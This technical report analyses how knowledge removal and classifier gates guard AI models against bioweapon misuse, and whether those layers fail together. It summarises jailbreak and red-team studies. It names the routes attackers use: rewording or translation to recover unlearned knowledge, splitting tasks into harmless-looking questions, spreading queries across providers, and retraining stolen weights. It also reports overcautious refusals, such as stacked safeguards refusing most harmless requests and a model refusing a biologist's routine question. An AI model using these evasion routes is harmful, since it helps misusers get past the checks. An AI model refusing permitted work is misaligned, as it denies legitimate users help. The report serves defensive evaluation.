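Circuit breaking changes the model's own weights, so it counts as unlearning in the sense used here, even though it blocks some of the same requests as a gate. It makes no separate decision to block a request and leaves no record that a developer could use to ban an account. A developer who discovers a new attack could tighten a separate classifier in an afternoon, but could not update circuit breaking that quickly. Circuit breaking also remains in any copy of the weights, but anyone who has a copy can train it away.

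The combination worked because a safeguard that responds to the subject of a text can act on that text even when the user supplies it, and the same reasoning applies to a gate. When the user supplies the relevant paper, removal fails almost every time, but the gate has more evidence than usual. This would tend to make the correlation between their failures negative. A user could weaken this effect by rewording or translating the paper.

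The success rates do not apply to a classifier gate, because a classifier and a circuit-broken model make different mistakes. The failure against the combined attack does not apply either, at least for a hosted model. Fine-tuning defeated circuit breaking because both act on the same weights. A gate runs separately, so a customer who fine-tunes the model through the developer's service does not change the gate, although the model may then write answers that the developers never tested the gate on.

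A gate that checks only the request and the answer will miss hazardous text that a search tool retrieves in between, unless the model repeats it in the answer. A developer that relies on the gate to catch hazardous information supplied in the model's context would also have to run the classifier on retrieved documents.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes another way removal could help a gate. A capable model that lacks some knowledge would have to work out the answer in its written reasoning instead of simply stating it. The classifier would then have much more text to judge, which might expose a disguised request. The idea is plausible for models that reason at length, but the paper does not test it.

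### Traces that ordinary tests miss

All the tests so far looked at what a model produces. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) looked inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of the training data, and had reported the model's poor predictions about mutations in human viruses as a sign that this filter worked.

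Wei and colleagues measured those predictions with a correlation that would be 0 for useless rankings of mutations and 1 for perfect ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 scored 0.034. Without changing the model, they then used 5,600 mutations with known effects to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a prediction. The probe scored up to 0.159, about the same as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes for 29 chip-hours raised its score without the probe to 0.164.

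A second probe, trained on only 37 influenza strains, predicted how deadly 332 others are to mice. Its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.46 with the true values. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

Part of this signal came from the labelled examples and the method. When Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a text model with no training on DNA sequences, it scored about 0.10 on mutations and 0.26 on influenza, each well over half of Evo 2's score. The rest is still evidence that Evo 2 represents something useful about viruses absent from its training data, most likely because they share features with the organisms in that data. But the correlations are modest, the second test covers one kind of virus, and Wei and colleagues say the results do not show a real-world threat.

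For a safety case, the main lesson is that testing a model's answers is not enough to show that removal is complete or nearly so. A developer could test the answers thousands of times and find nothing useful, yet someone with the weights could still extract predictions from the model. The finding matters less for the hosted version, whose users see only answers and cannot fit a probe to the activations.

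A filter that removes one dangerous species but keeps its close relatives gives little protection against an attacker who can fine-tune the model, because the model can generalise from them. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on one genus of viruses with a species held out, 50 steps, taking less than an hour on one chip, were enough for the model to predict the missing species' DNA about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Generalising to a missing genus was much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps brought only a 20 percent improvement, and in another, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

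Activations can also help the defender, since some gates classify them instead of the text. If removal left a model unable to represent a hazardous subject, such a gate might fail to detect that subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* partly tests this, using medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject. Probes on filtered models distinguished medical from other text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A gate built this way could probably still detect that a request concerned a removed subject, but it might be less able to separate dangerous questions within that subject from harmless ones, and so might turn away more legitimate researchers.

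### Small models and stand-in exams

Newer experiments suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the medical performance of one trained with medical words and phrases deleted, using about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were deleted instead, which is the more common method, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, report that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widens as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method, which trains a separate module for each sensitive subject that the developer can switch off, closely matched the effect of filtering.

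In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues found that the unfiltered model's score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. Filtering prevented most of the improvement, but the filtered model still got better with size, so the widening gap does not mean that filtered models become safer as they grow. An argument that a model is safe depends on what the filtered model can do, which a comparison with a more capable unfiltered model does not establish.

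The trend might also reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that the filter misses, or from a few examples supplied by a search tool. Even the largest of these models are far smaller than the commercial systems for which developers write safety cases.

The choice of benchmark is another limitation, particularly in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues took their hazardous terms from the WMDP papers, fine-tuned their models on the same papers, and tested them with questions drawn from the same kind of source. This keeps the experiment clean, but it tests the filter on the topics it was built to catch. Text on a hazardous topic that the benchmark left out could pass through the filter without affecting the score.

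Multiple-choice scores also cannot show whether a model gives useful help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports one of the few tests of written answers, in which another model graded replies to common medical questions. Filtering words and phrases made the replies roughly ten to twenty times less correct, and filtering documents had a smaller effect. Some of the wrong replies were mostly coherent, including one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Such an answer would do little to help a misuser if an output classifier let it through. A developer testing a gate around a filtered model should therefore measure how often the gate misses answers that are still useful, since its miss rate across all the model's answers could be quite different.

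The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered single questions and had no tools. The open-book test imitates a search engine that always finds the right page, but the models did no searching. An agent that can search, read and try again over many steps could find much of what the filter removed, which would make removal less effective. Each of those steps would also give a gate another chance to detect misuse. None of these experiments measured which effect is larger.

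## Measurements of whether stacked safeguards fail together

Nobody appears to have measured how often removal and a gate fail together, but researchers have measured other combinations of safeguards. In the most thorough study, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models and attacked the safeguards one at a time, in pairs and all together. The safeguards screen requests, screen answers or change how the model responds, but none removes knowledge from the model. The results therefore can't supply a figure for removal plus a gate, but they show which figures a developer would need and how easily the wrong one misleads.

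Few studies have measured whether stacked safeguards fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) analyzed in theory how seven alignment techniques might fail, and called for experiments on which failures the techniques share. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that people who recommend stacking safeguards around language models usually justify it by how different the safeguards look, without testing whether they fail on different inputs.

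### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose one safeguard blocks garbled text and another blocks text whose meaning is plainly harmful. An attacker seeking help with one harmful task might get past each safeguard separately, using a fluent prompt for the first and a garbled prompt for the second. Each prompt would fail against the other safeguard. Whether the safeguards "fail together" depends on whether the tester records failures by task or by prompt.

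Both safeguards fail on that task if the attacker may write a new prompt for each one. The formula for joint failure requires both to face the same prompt, and in that case they never fail together.

Neither result shows how often an attacker would beat the full system, because layers that run in sequence can affect each other, and an attacker can keep looking for the rare prompt that gets past all of them. A fixed set of test prompts may not contain that prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured the full system's failure rate separately.

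### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their main model was Vicuna-7B, which has little safety training. They chose a weak model because a safeguard that never fails has no pattern of failures to study. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more such requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack to try each task against each safeguard separately, with information about which safeguard was in place. They ran it three times with different random starting points, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and had another model grade the answers. They later added a second kind of attack. The table gives the results for Vicuna, along with the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

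| Safeguard | How it works | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly test | Blocks prompts with odd surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Classifies the model's activations at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
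| Middle probe | Does the same at a middle stage | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to check request and answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model is the safeguard, of the seven, most like a classifier gate as a developer would deploy it. It is also the only one that greatly reduces the success rate of the first attack. The perturbation aggregator reduces it slightly, and the other five leave it within the margin of error for the unprotected model.

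The second attack had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget and succeeded less often against nearly every target. But it got past the guard 19 percent of the time, about six times as often as the first attack. The guard lowered the second attack's success rate by about three percentage points, from 22 percent against the unprotected model, though this comparison is rough because attacks on a safeguard got more search than attacks on the unprotected model. The refusal prompt, which was useless against the first attack, worked best against the second.

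A developer that had tried only the first attack would have reported a 3 percent failure rate for its gate in its safety case. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model, and that a figure quoted without all three does not apply to other settings.

### Agreement with no safeguard present

Two safeguards can fail on the same tasks because some tasks are easier to get out of the model, and any attack tends to succeed on those. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this background agreement by comparing three runs of the first attack against the unprotected model. Success on the tasks correlated between pairs of runs at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. The failures of two safeguards must correlate clearly above that level before anyone can attribute the overlap to the safeguards themselves.

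No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the background level. The 15 pairs that leave out the guard had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, which would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses without the background comparison. Five of them exceeded the background level of 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three background figures. Grading hardly affects this result. When one of the researchers read 618 of the answers and replaced the grader's verdicts with their own, the background level fell to 0.59 and no pair without the guard exceeded it.

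They also measured the effect of difficulty directly, using each task's success rate against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation among those 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71 percent of the association. Under a different statistical model, the share is 83 percent. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs predicts this kind of pattern.

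The safeguards are still far from independent. If two safeguards each fail on 74 percent of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.62, both fail on about 67 percent of tasks, compared with 55 percent if they were independent. These joint failures help an attacker equally whether they come from a shared flaw or an easy task. The cause matters to a developer choosing safeguards, though, because replacing one safeguard with another built on a different principle will do little about tasks that are easy for the attacker.

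The six pairs that include the guard had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values mostly reflect how rarely the guard failed (9 of 300 attempts), not diversity between the layers. When two layers fail on 3 and 72 percent of tasks, their correlation can be at most about 0.11. The guard and the likelihood filter reached that maximum because the filter failed on practically every task on which the guard did. Nine failures are too few to prove much, but the correlation between a strong gate and a partly filtered model would likewise be low even if removal never helped when the gate failed.

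The comparison on Llama-2 was inconclusive. The attack succeeded on only about 15 percent of tasks, and the three background correlations (0.50, 0.24 and 0.17) varied too much to serve as a baseline. The first two runs seemed to confirm the Vicuna results, but the third overturned that conclusion. Difficulty accounted for 34 percent of the association on Llama-2, so developers cannot assume that the 71 percent figure applies to their own models.

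### The same prompts sent to every safeguard

To measure how often safeguards fail on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all the attacks and sent each one to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answer all 800 times. The token-anomaly test blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe blocked 30, so four of the seven layers did almost nothing against these prompts.

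This is easy to miss, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always sending the same prompts to the unprotected model too. If a safeguard's results match the unprotected model's, it adds nothing, whatever its correlation with the other safeguards.

In the same check on Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The token-anomaly test blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded. A gate in front of a filtered model could likewise seem more protective than it is, by blocking hazardous requests that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

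These figures come from a single run, so there is no background level to compare them with.

### What got through the assembled layers

A developer that has tested each layer separately can predict the whole system's result by counting the tasks on which every layer failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the result of using the first attack on the assembled layers.

| Layers assembled | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured | Best single layer |
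|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly test | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly test and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With the guard included, too few attacks succeeded to allow a comparison. In the other five rows, more attacks got through than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Six layers did better than the best single layer, but by 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. Multiplying the six failure rates would have given a much worse estimate, about 14 percent. On Llama-2, the six layers let through 6.3 percent of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3 percent and 5.3 percent for the best single layer.

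Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance variation in the attacks could account for much of it. The prediction counts a task only if every separate attack on it succeeded, and an attack that works once may fail when repeated. Two runs against the unprotected model give a rough size for this effect. Each succeeded on about 74 percent of tasks, and with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on about 67 percent. A tester who treated those runs as tests of two different layers would predict a 7-point reduction from layers that don't exist. The gaps for the four real pairs are 7 to 9 points. Under either explanation, combining separate tests underestimated the attack success rate.

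Alotaibi and Ahmed had seen the opposite in an earlier version of the experiment. Results from separate attacks implied that 19 percent of tasks would get through six layers, but the attack on the assembled layers got none through because it never found a prompt that all six would admit. The later version changed both the attack and the thresholds at which safeguards block a prompt, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal. An attack on an assembled system may also fail because it is too weak. The seven layers around Llama-2 stopped all 300 attempts, but even for that attack the result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 percent.

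Other researchers have shown that attackers can defeat layered safeguards in stages, as *STACK* (2025) reports.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report more encouraging results. They tested combinations of 15 safeguards, and their strongest recommended combination cut the success of five representative attacks by 97.4 percent on average. A simpler combination used two classifiers on the request, which alone cut success by 82.3 percent, and two on the answer, which alone cut it by 83.7 percent. If the two pairs had failed independently, the combination would have left 2.9 percent of the original success rate, but it left 5.4 percent. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks, but adding the second pair clearly helped.

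The two studies differ mainly in the attacker. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular safeguards. Their results therefore apply to people who reuse known techniques, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's apply to an adaptive attacker. Luo and Han also left out safeguards that developers apply during training, such as cleaning the training data, so their study does not measure the effect of knowledge removal.

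### Refusing harmless requests

Adding layers can also increase refusals of harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the layers one at a time, 60 of the 100 harmless requests drew a refusal from at least one layer. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no layer refused by itself. Two of the layers change the model's input or which answer it returns, and combining them with the rest seems to produce refusals that neither causes alone. The assembled system also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

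The guard alone refused 26 of the 100. Adding the other six layers raised refusals to 83 percent but lowered the first attack's success only from 3.0 to 2.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer that added layers as a precaution could make its product nearly useless for some customers without making it measurably safer.

Stacking does not have to cause this many refusals of harmless prompts. On two newer models, Luo and Han's recommended combinations refused between 1.2 and 8.0 percent of 250 such prompts, and the models without safeguards refused none. Both studies used prompts that resemble harmful ones, so most users would meet refusals less often.

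However, biologists ask such questions in their ordinary work. In the bede.im post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 how a soap-like compound breaks open mammalian cells in patient samples, a step in a method for diagnosing infections. The model refused on biosecurity grounds, but an older Claude model and several open-weight models answered.

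Removal also makes the model less useful to the same people, but a count of refusals would miss this, because a filtered model may give a biologist a poor answer instead of declining. To reduce this problem, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the fully capable model by training the filtered one further on the missing material instead of starting again.

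Knowledge removal and a classifier gate may deny legitimate users some of the same help. If a gate already blocks most questions about a subject, removing the model's knowledge of that subject takes away little more. But this overlap would be largest when both safeguards cover the same subjects, and then they would probably have the same gaps too.

### Applying the three quantities to removal and a gate

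Each quantity calls for a different test.

| Question | Test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the same topics past each layer? | Attack the filtered model without a gate and, separately, the gate around an unfiltered model | Whether any single request defeats both layers |
| Does the same request defeat both layers? | Send requests to the filtered model, recording what the gate would block without enforcing it | How often an attacker could find such requests |
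| How often does an attacker beat the assembled system? | Attack the filtered model behind its own gate | How much each layer contributed |

In the second test, the tester records the gate's decisions without enforcing them. This lets the tester see the answers the gate would have stopped and lets the output classifier judge the filtered model's own answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards all surround one unchanged model, so a task that the model readily helps with is easy for the attacker whichever layer is in the way. Knowledge removal changes the model itself, which could change the correlation between the layers' failures. It might make the easiest topics hard and so break the correlation, or it might leave the model able to answer mainly questions that rest on ordinary textbook science, which a gate is also more likely to let through. Testers should therefore measure difficulty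 on the unfiltered model and then check whether the same topics are still easy after filtering.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied combinations of checks on AI agents' actions. A fixed set of rules and an AI judge came much closer to failing independently than two AI judges did, although no attacker adapted to the checks. Knowledge removal and a classifier gate also differ from each other, which is a reason for some optimism about combining them, but only measuring how often they fail together could show how much optimism is justified.

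Knowledge removal makes attacks harder to grade because the model may comply but give a confident, wrong answer. A grader who checks only for compliance would count that answer as a successful attack, and removal would appear to have had no effect.

### The missing experiment

The basic design has four conditions.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered model** | How much help the attacker gets with neither layer | What the gate does alone |
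| **Filtered model** | What removal does alone | What the two layers do together |

The two models should differ only in the filtering of their training data. The matched models that O'Brien and colleagues released meet this condition, but they may be too weak. If the unfiltered model can rarely give useful help, filtering can't reduce that help by much. A larger pair would be better, perhaps with a harmless specialist subject in place of weapons work, so that the testers don't produce dangerous material. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two checks that take little effort before a study of this kind. One is that attacks on the unprotected model sometimes succeed, and the other is that the model answers some harmless requests.

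The same gate, with the same threshold, should go around both models. An adaptive attacker who knows which layers are present should attack each of the four systems from scratch, with the same budget. The test should include more than one kind of attack, because the guard performed very differently against two kinds. Each attack needs at least three runs, since a third run changed the results on Llama-2. Experts who don't know which system wrote an answer should grade the answers. They should also grade answers to legitimate questions, so that the testers can compare how much each layer impairs legitimate use.

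The most informative comparison is between the gated system with knowledge removal and the gated system without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks succeed 60 percent of the time with neither layer, 20 percent with removal alone and 6 percent with the gate alone. If removal cuts success to a third behind the gate, as it does on its own, attacks will succeed 2 percent of the time against both layers. A result near 6 percent would mean that removal adds little to the gate, and a result below 2 percent would mean that each layer makes the other more effective.

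Telling these outcomes apart could take many attacks. By a standard calculation, about 370 attempts on each gated system would usually be enough to distinguish 6 percent from 2 percent, but distinguishing 6 percent from 5 percent would take about 8,000. Using the same topics for both systems would reduce these numbers somewhat. The testers could also weaken the gate on purpose, much as Alotaibi and Ahmed left out the guard, although the result might not hold for a stronger gate. Or they could record how long each attack took to succeed, which gives more information per attempt and fits the effort-based estimates of Clymer and colleagues.

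The testers should run all four conditions both with and without a search tool that can find the missing material. Testing only without the tool would make removal look more effective than it is, since an attacker who can't get the knowledge from the model will try to supply it. When the tool is available, removal alone might do very little, but removal and the gate together could still do better than the gate alone if the gate also reads the documents that the filtered model has to fetch.

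## Whether one disguised request can defeat both layers

A disguised request defeats both layers only if it gets past the gate and the model can still give a useful answer. Whether the model can answer depends partly on how the developer removed the knowledge. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning it, whereas unlearning may only suppress it.

### What a disguise should do to each layer

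Knowledge that a model never learned should stay absent however somebody words the question. Suppressed knowledge may return if the question looks unlike those in the unlearning data, for instance because the user has reworded it, translated it or put worked examples in front of it. The same changes can make a request look unlike the examples that the developer used to train the gate. If the developer used unlearning, both layers should therefore tend to fail on the same disguised requests, which is a positive failure correlation. If the developer used filtering, a disguise should weaken only the gate and add no correlation. (The failures could still be correlated by topic, since general science covers some hazardous subjects better than others.)

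In this invented example, users disguise half of all hazardous requests. Each of the two models below usefully answers 20 percent of requests overall, and the gate misses 5 percent.

| | Gate misses | Suppressed: model answers | Suppressed: both fail | Never learned: model answers | Never learned: both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Disguised requests | 9% | 35% | 3.15% | 20% | 1.8% |
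| Overall | 5% | 20% | 1.6% | 20% | 1% |

When knowledge is suppressed, the correlation between the two layers' failures is only about 0.07. But an attacker would disguise every request, and the joint failure rate would then be 3.15 percent instead of 1.8 percent. Repeated attempts would widen the gap, because each new wording is also another chance to bring the suppressed knowledge back.

### Unlearned models under rewording and translation

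Early evidence suggested that simple prompt changes could partly undo suppression. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied two unlearning methods to two models and found that such changes raised scores on hazard exams by up to 1,750 percent. The largest increase was from 1.0 to 17.8 percent, on an exam where guessing scores 25 percent. The unlearned models often gave no usable answer, so much of the improvement came from getting them to answer at all. On the biology exam, only one of the four unlearned models ended up more than five points above chance, rising from 3.0 to 37.4 percent, compared with 71.0 percent before unlearning.

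In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried similar changes on eight methods. With seven of them, including circuit breaking, no rewording or translation brought back much hazardous biology knowledge. Four of those seven also lowered the model's general ability, which may explain part of their resistance. With the eighth, irrelevant text placed before the question raised the model's score from about 30 to 57.3 percent, not far below the original model's 66.5. Jang and colleagues attribute many earlier reports of recovered knowledge to problems with answer format.

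These were fixed rewordings, but an adaptive attacker would keep trying new ones. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for better wordings, which raised success on 100 hazardous-biology questions from 21–32 percent to 31–93 percent, depending on the unlearning method. The search had access to the correct answers and many attempts at each multiple-choice question, so even a model that had never learned the material would probably have scored above chance.

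Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found a similar contrast with facts about two invented authors. Plain translation into seven languages recovered the facts in about 3 percent of cases. Adaptive rewording succeeded 73 to 84 percent of the time, close to the 87.5 percent for a model with no unlearning. They counted partial disclosure as success, and they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven of the ten answers they checked by hand.

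The best test of suppression is a comparison with a model never trained on the facts. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) makes this comparison, also with invented authors. When asked in English, a model trained on the facts gave the correct answers a probability of 0.98, and a model never trained on them gave 0.09. Models that had unlearned the facts in one of nine other languages still gave between 0.29 and 0.78. A model that had unlearned them in English gave 0.00, below the 0.09 from the model never trained on them. Unlearning had trained it to avoid the correct answers, which requires some trace of what they are.

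Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended the comparison to 174 combinations of language and script. On their scale, 0 means that a model is no more likely to produce the right answer than one that never saw the facts, and 100 means that unlearning had no effect. They unlearned facts in one language until the score there fell to about 5. The average score in the worst other language was still 26, 49 or 75, depending on the method. Most of the worst languages had little text available for training, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult. Unlearning in every language is a difficult remedy because it did more damage to the models' other abilities. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which forgetting often carries over to closely related languages but can weaken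 considerably across scripts.

Invented facts learned in a short round of training may be easier or harder to suppress than biology learned from thousands of documents. The method that left a score of 75 in the experiments by Skow and colleagues also held up in the biology tests by Jang and colleagues. Still, the July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, found no method that makes a model equivalent to one trained without the material. A developer that relies on unlearning should therefore expect failures of unlearning to correlate positively with failures of the gate until adaptive tests show otherwise.

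There is less direct evidence about knowledge a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data resisted worked examples and computer-optimised prompts fairly well, especially on the cloze test, but they did not test translation.

That resistance depends on the filter having caught the hazardous material in every language. O'Brien and colleagues list the many languages of internet text as one difficulty of filtering. Skow and colleagues found that models trained on facts in one language could often answer questions about them in another. If the filter misses a hazardous document because it works poorly in that document's language, the model could therefore still help someone who asks in English.

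### Gates under the same changes

Rewording a response can change a gate's verdict, as the prediction assumes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased responses that six open guard models had classified. Depending on the guard, 36 to 75 percent of the responses it had confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Fewer than 1 percent of the confidently safe responses changed label. The responses came from a dataset about offensive speech, so the figures may not hold for biology. Extra training on paraphrases partly fixed the weakness, after which about 10 percent of unsafe labels changed in the larger guards and 7 percent in the smaller ones.

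Translation causes similar trouble. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard trained only on English misses far more harmful prompts in translation. When its developers added only translations of harmful prompts to the training data, the guard began to flag harmless sentences in other scripts, so they had to add harmless translations too. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a later guard for answers in 17 languages. That guard missed 4.6 percent of harmful responses in English and 22.2 percent in Hindi.

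A request in a language with little training data could defeat both layers, because the developer has few examples in that language for either unlearning or training the gate. But *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that simple translation is no longer an effective way to get past chatbots' safeguards, while spreading the harmful intent over several turns still is.

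All these studies tested unlearned models and safeguards separately. They support the predicted direction of the correlation but say little about its size.

### Hazards that look like ordinary biology

A request can leave a hazard out of its wording instead of describing it differently. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 fictional research tasks like this, where the danger becomes clear only when somebody analyses the attached data. It also contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. The researchers gave both sets to 16 combinations of a commercial model and the software that runs it as an agent.

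The 16 combinations refused between 1 and 62 percent of the concealed hazards, and between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations, so a system that caught more hazards generally did so by refusing more biology tasks of every kind.

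The design partly explains why routine tasks fared worse. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks without obvious warning words, while many of the routine ones mention toxins or pathogens. The results therefore show that a filter that reacts to vocabulary gives little protection when a hazardous request avoids warning words, not that these filters do worse than chance on hazardous requests in general. Asking a model to assess the risk instead of doing the task helped slightly. GPT-5.5 and Grok models recognised 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the concealed hazards this way, compared with 13 percent when given the task, though few tasks got past the filters to be counted.

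Knowledge removal may do little about disguised requests. In the example that Wintermute and colleagues published, the user wants help with standard laboratory work, and only the attached file reveals what the work would produce. A filtered model would still know the standard techniques, because the developer wants it to. These tasks are the best evidence so far that a single disguised request could defeat both layers, even if the model never learned any hazardous biology, but nobody tested a filtered model on them.

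The paper could not isolate the commercial systems' input classifiers because those systems were closed. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a follow-up by the company that helped build the benchmark, tested six open classifiers alone on 33 of the concealed hazards and 40 routine, legitimate tasks. The data was placed directly in the prompt. The most effective classifier caught 76 percent of the hazards but also blocked 55 percent of the legitimate tasks. It applied its weapons category 34 times on legitimate tasks and 3 times on hazards.

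Gates work better on direct questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that models should not answer for general users and 144 that they should. The refusal rate for hazardous questions, counting refusals by either the model or its provider's filter, ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent across models. The model that refused the most hazardous questions also refused nearly a quarter of the acceptable ones, mostly those close to the boundary between the two groups.

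These figures go out of date quickly. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, and GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. The companies have since released newer models. A failure correlation measured with one version of a gate may not apply to the next.

### Which layer fails on each route

Disguise is only one of the routes by which an attacker might get past the layers.

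| Route | Never-learned knowledge | Suppressed knowledge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, translation or added examples | Stays absent if the filter caught the material in every language | May return, depending on the method | Misses more requests |
| A task split into harmless-looking questions | No protection where general science is enough | No protection where general science is enough | Fails if it checks each question alone |
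| Supplied context | No protection | Usually none, though circuit breaking can help | Can catch the text if it reads and recognises it |
| Stolen or released weights | Lasts until somebody trains the knowledge in | Often returns after a little training | Absent |
| A hazard missing from a shared definition | Never removed | Never suppressed | Admits the request |

An attacker who splits a task into separate questions can defeat both layers on every question and still not complete the task. If each question is ordinary science, the model answers it and the gate has no grounds to block it. But someone must know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, and a model without the specialist knowledge is less able to help with that. A gate that reviews whole conversations, or everything an account has asked, might detect the pattern. Testers should therefore grade the finished task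 as well as each answer. Otherwise they will count many joint failures even if the attacker never gets the one essential step.

An attacker could also spread the questions over several companies' models, so that no single gate receives them all. Marshall and colleagues found that this helped little with the least protected models, since one alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions and six together answered 388. It helped more with better-protected models, where using Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside GPT-5.5 raised the number of answered questions by 9.3 percent. The questions were not parts of a single task, so the effect on a split task could be larger or smaller.

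The layers complement each other most clearly when the user supplies the hazardous text, because the text that defeats removal also gives the gate something to detect. The concealed tasks show the limit of this argument, since the filters missed most of the evidence even though it was in the attached data. A gate is more likely to recognise a hazardous paper in plain prose than a file of genetic sequences. Adding text can also change a gate's verdict on the request itself. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) proposes measuring how often a guardrail's label changes when a search tool adds documents.

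Anyone with stolen or released weights can run the model without the gate, so the remaining protection depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web text, not selected for hazardous material, and the biology scores returned to roughly their original level, in most cases within 100 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, regained nothing from similar training. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) call removal shallow if small changes to the weights can reverse it, and argue that developers should test for this directly instead of testing only the unmodified model. For a hosted model, shallow removal matters mainly because it may also be vulnerable to reworded requests.

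### A hazard that nobody listed

If the definition behind both layers omits a hazard, an attacker can get information about it by asking a plain question, whereas the other routes require getting past a safeguard. This is an error in the design of the layers, and more training examples would not correct it if the people labelling them used the same definition.

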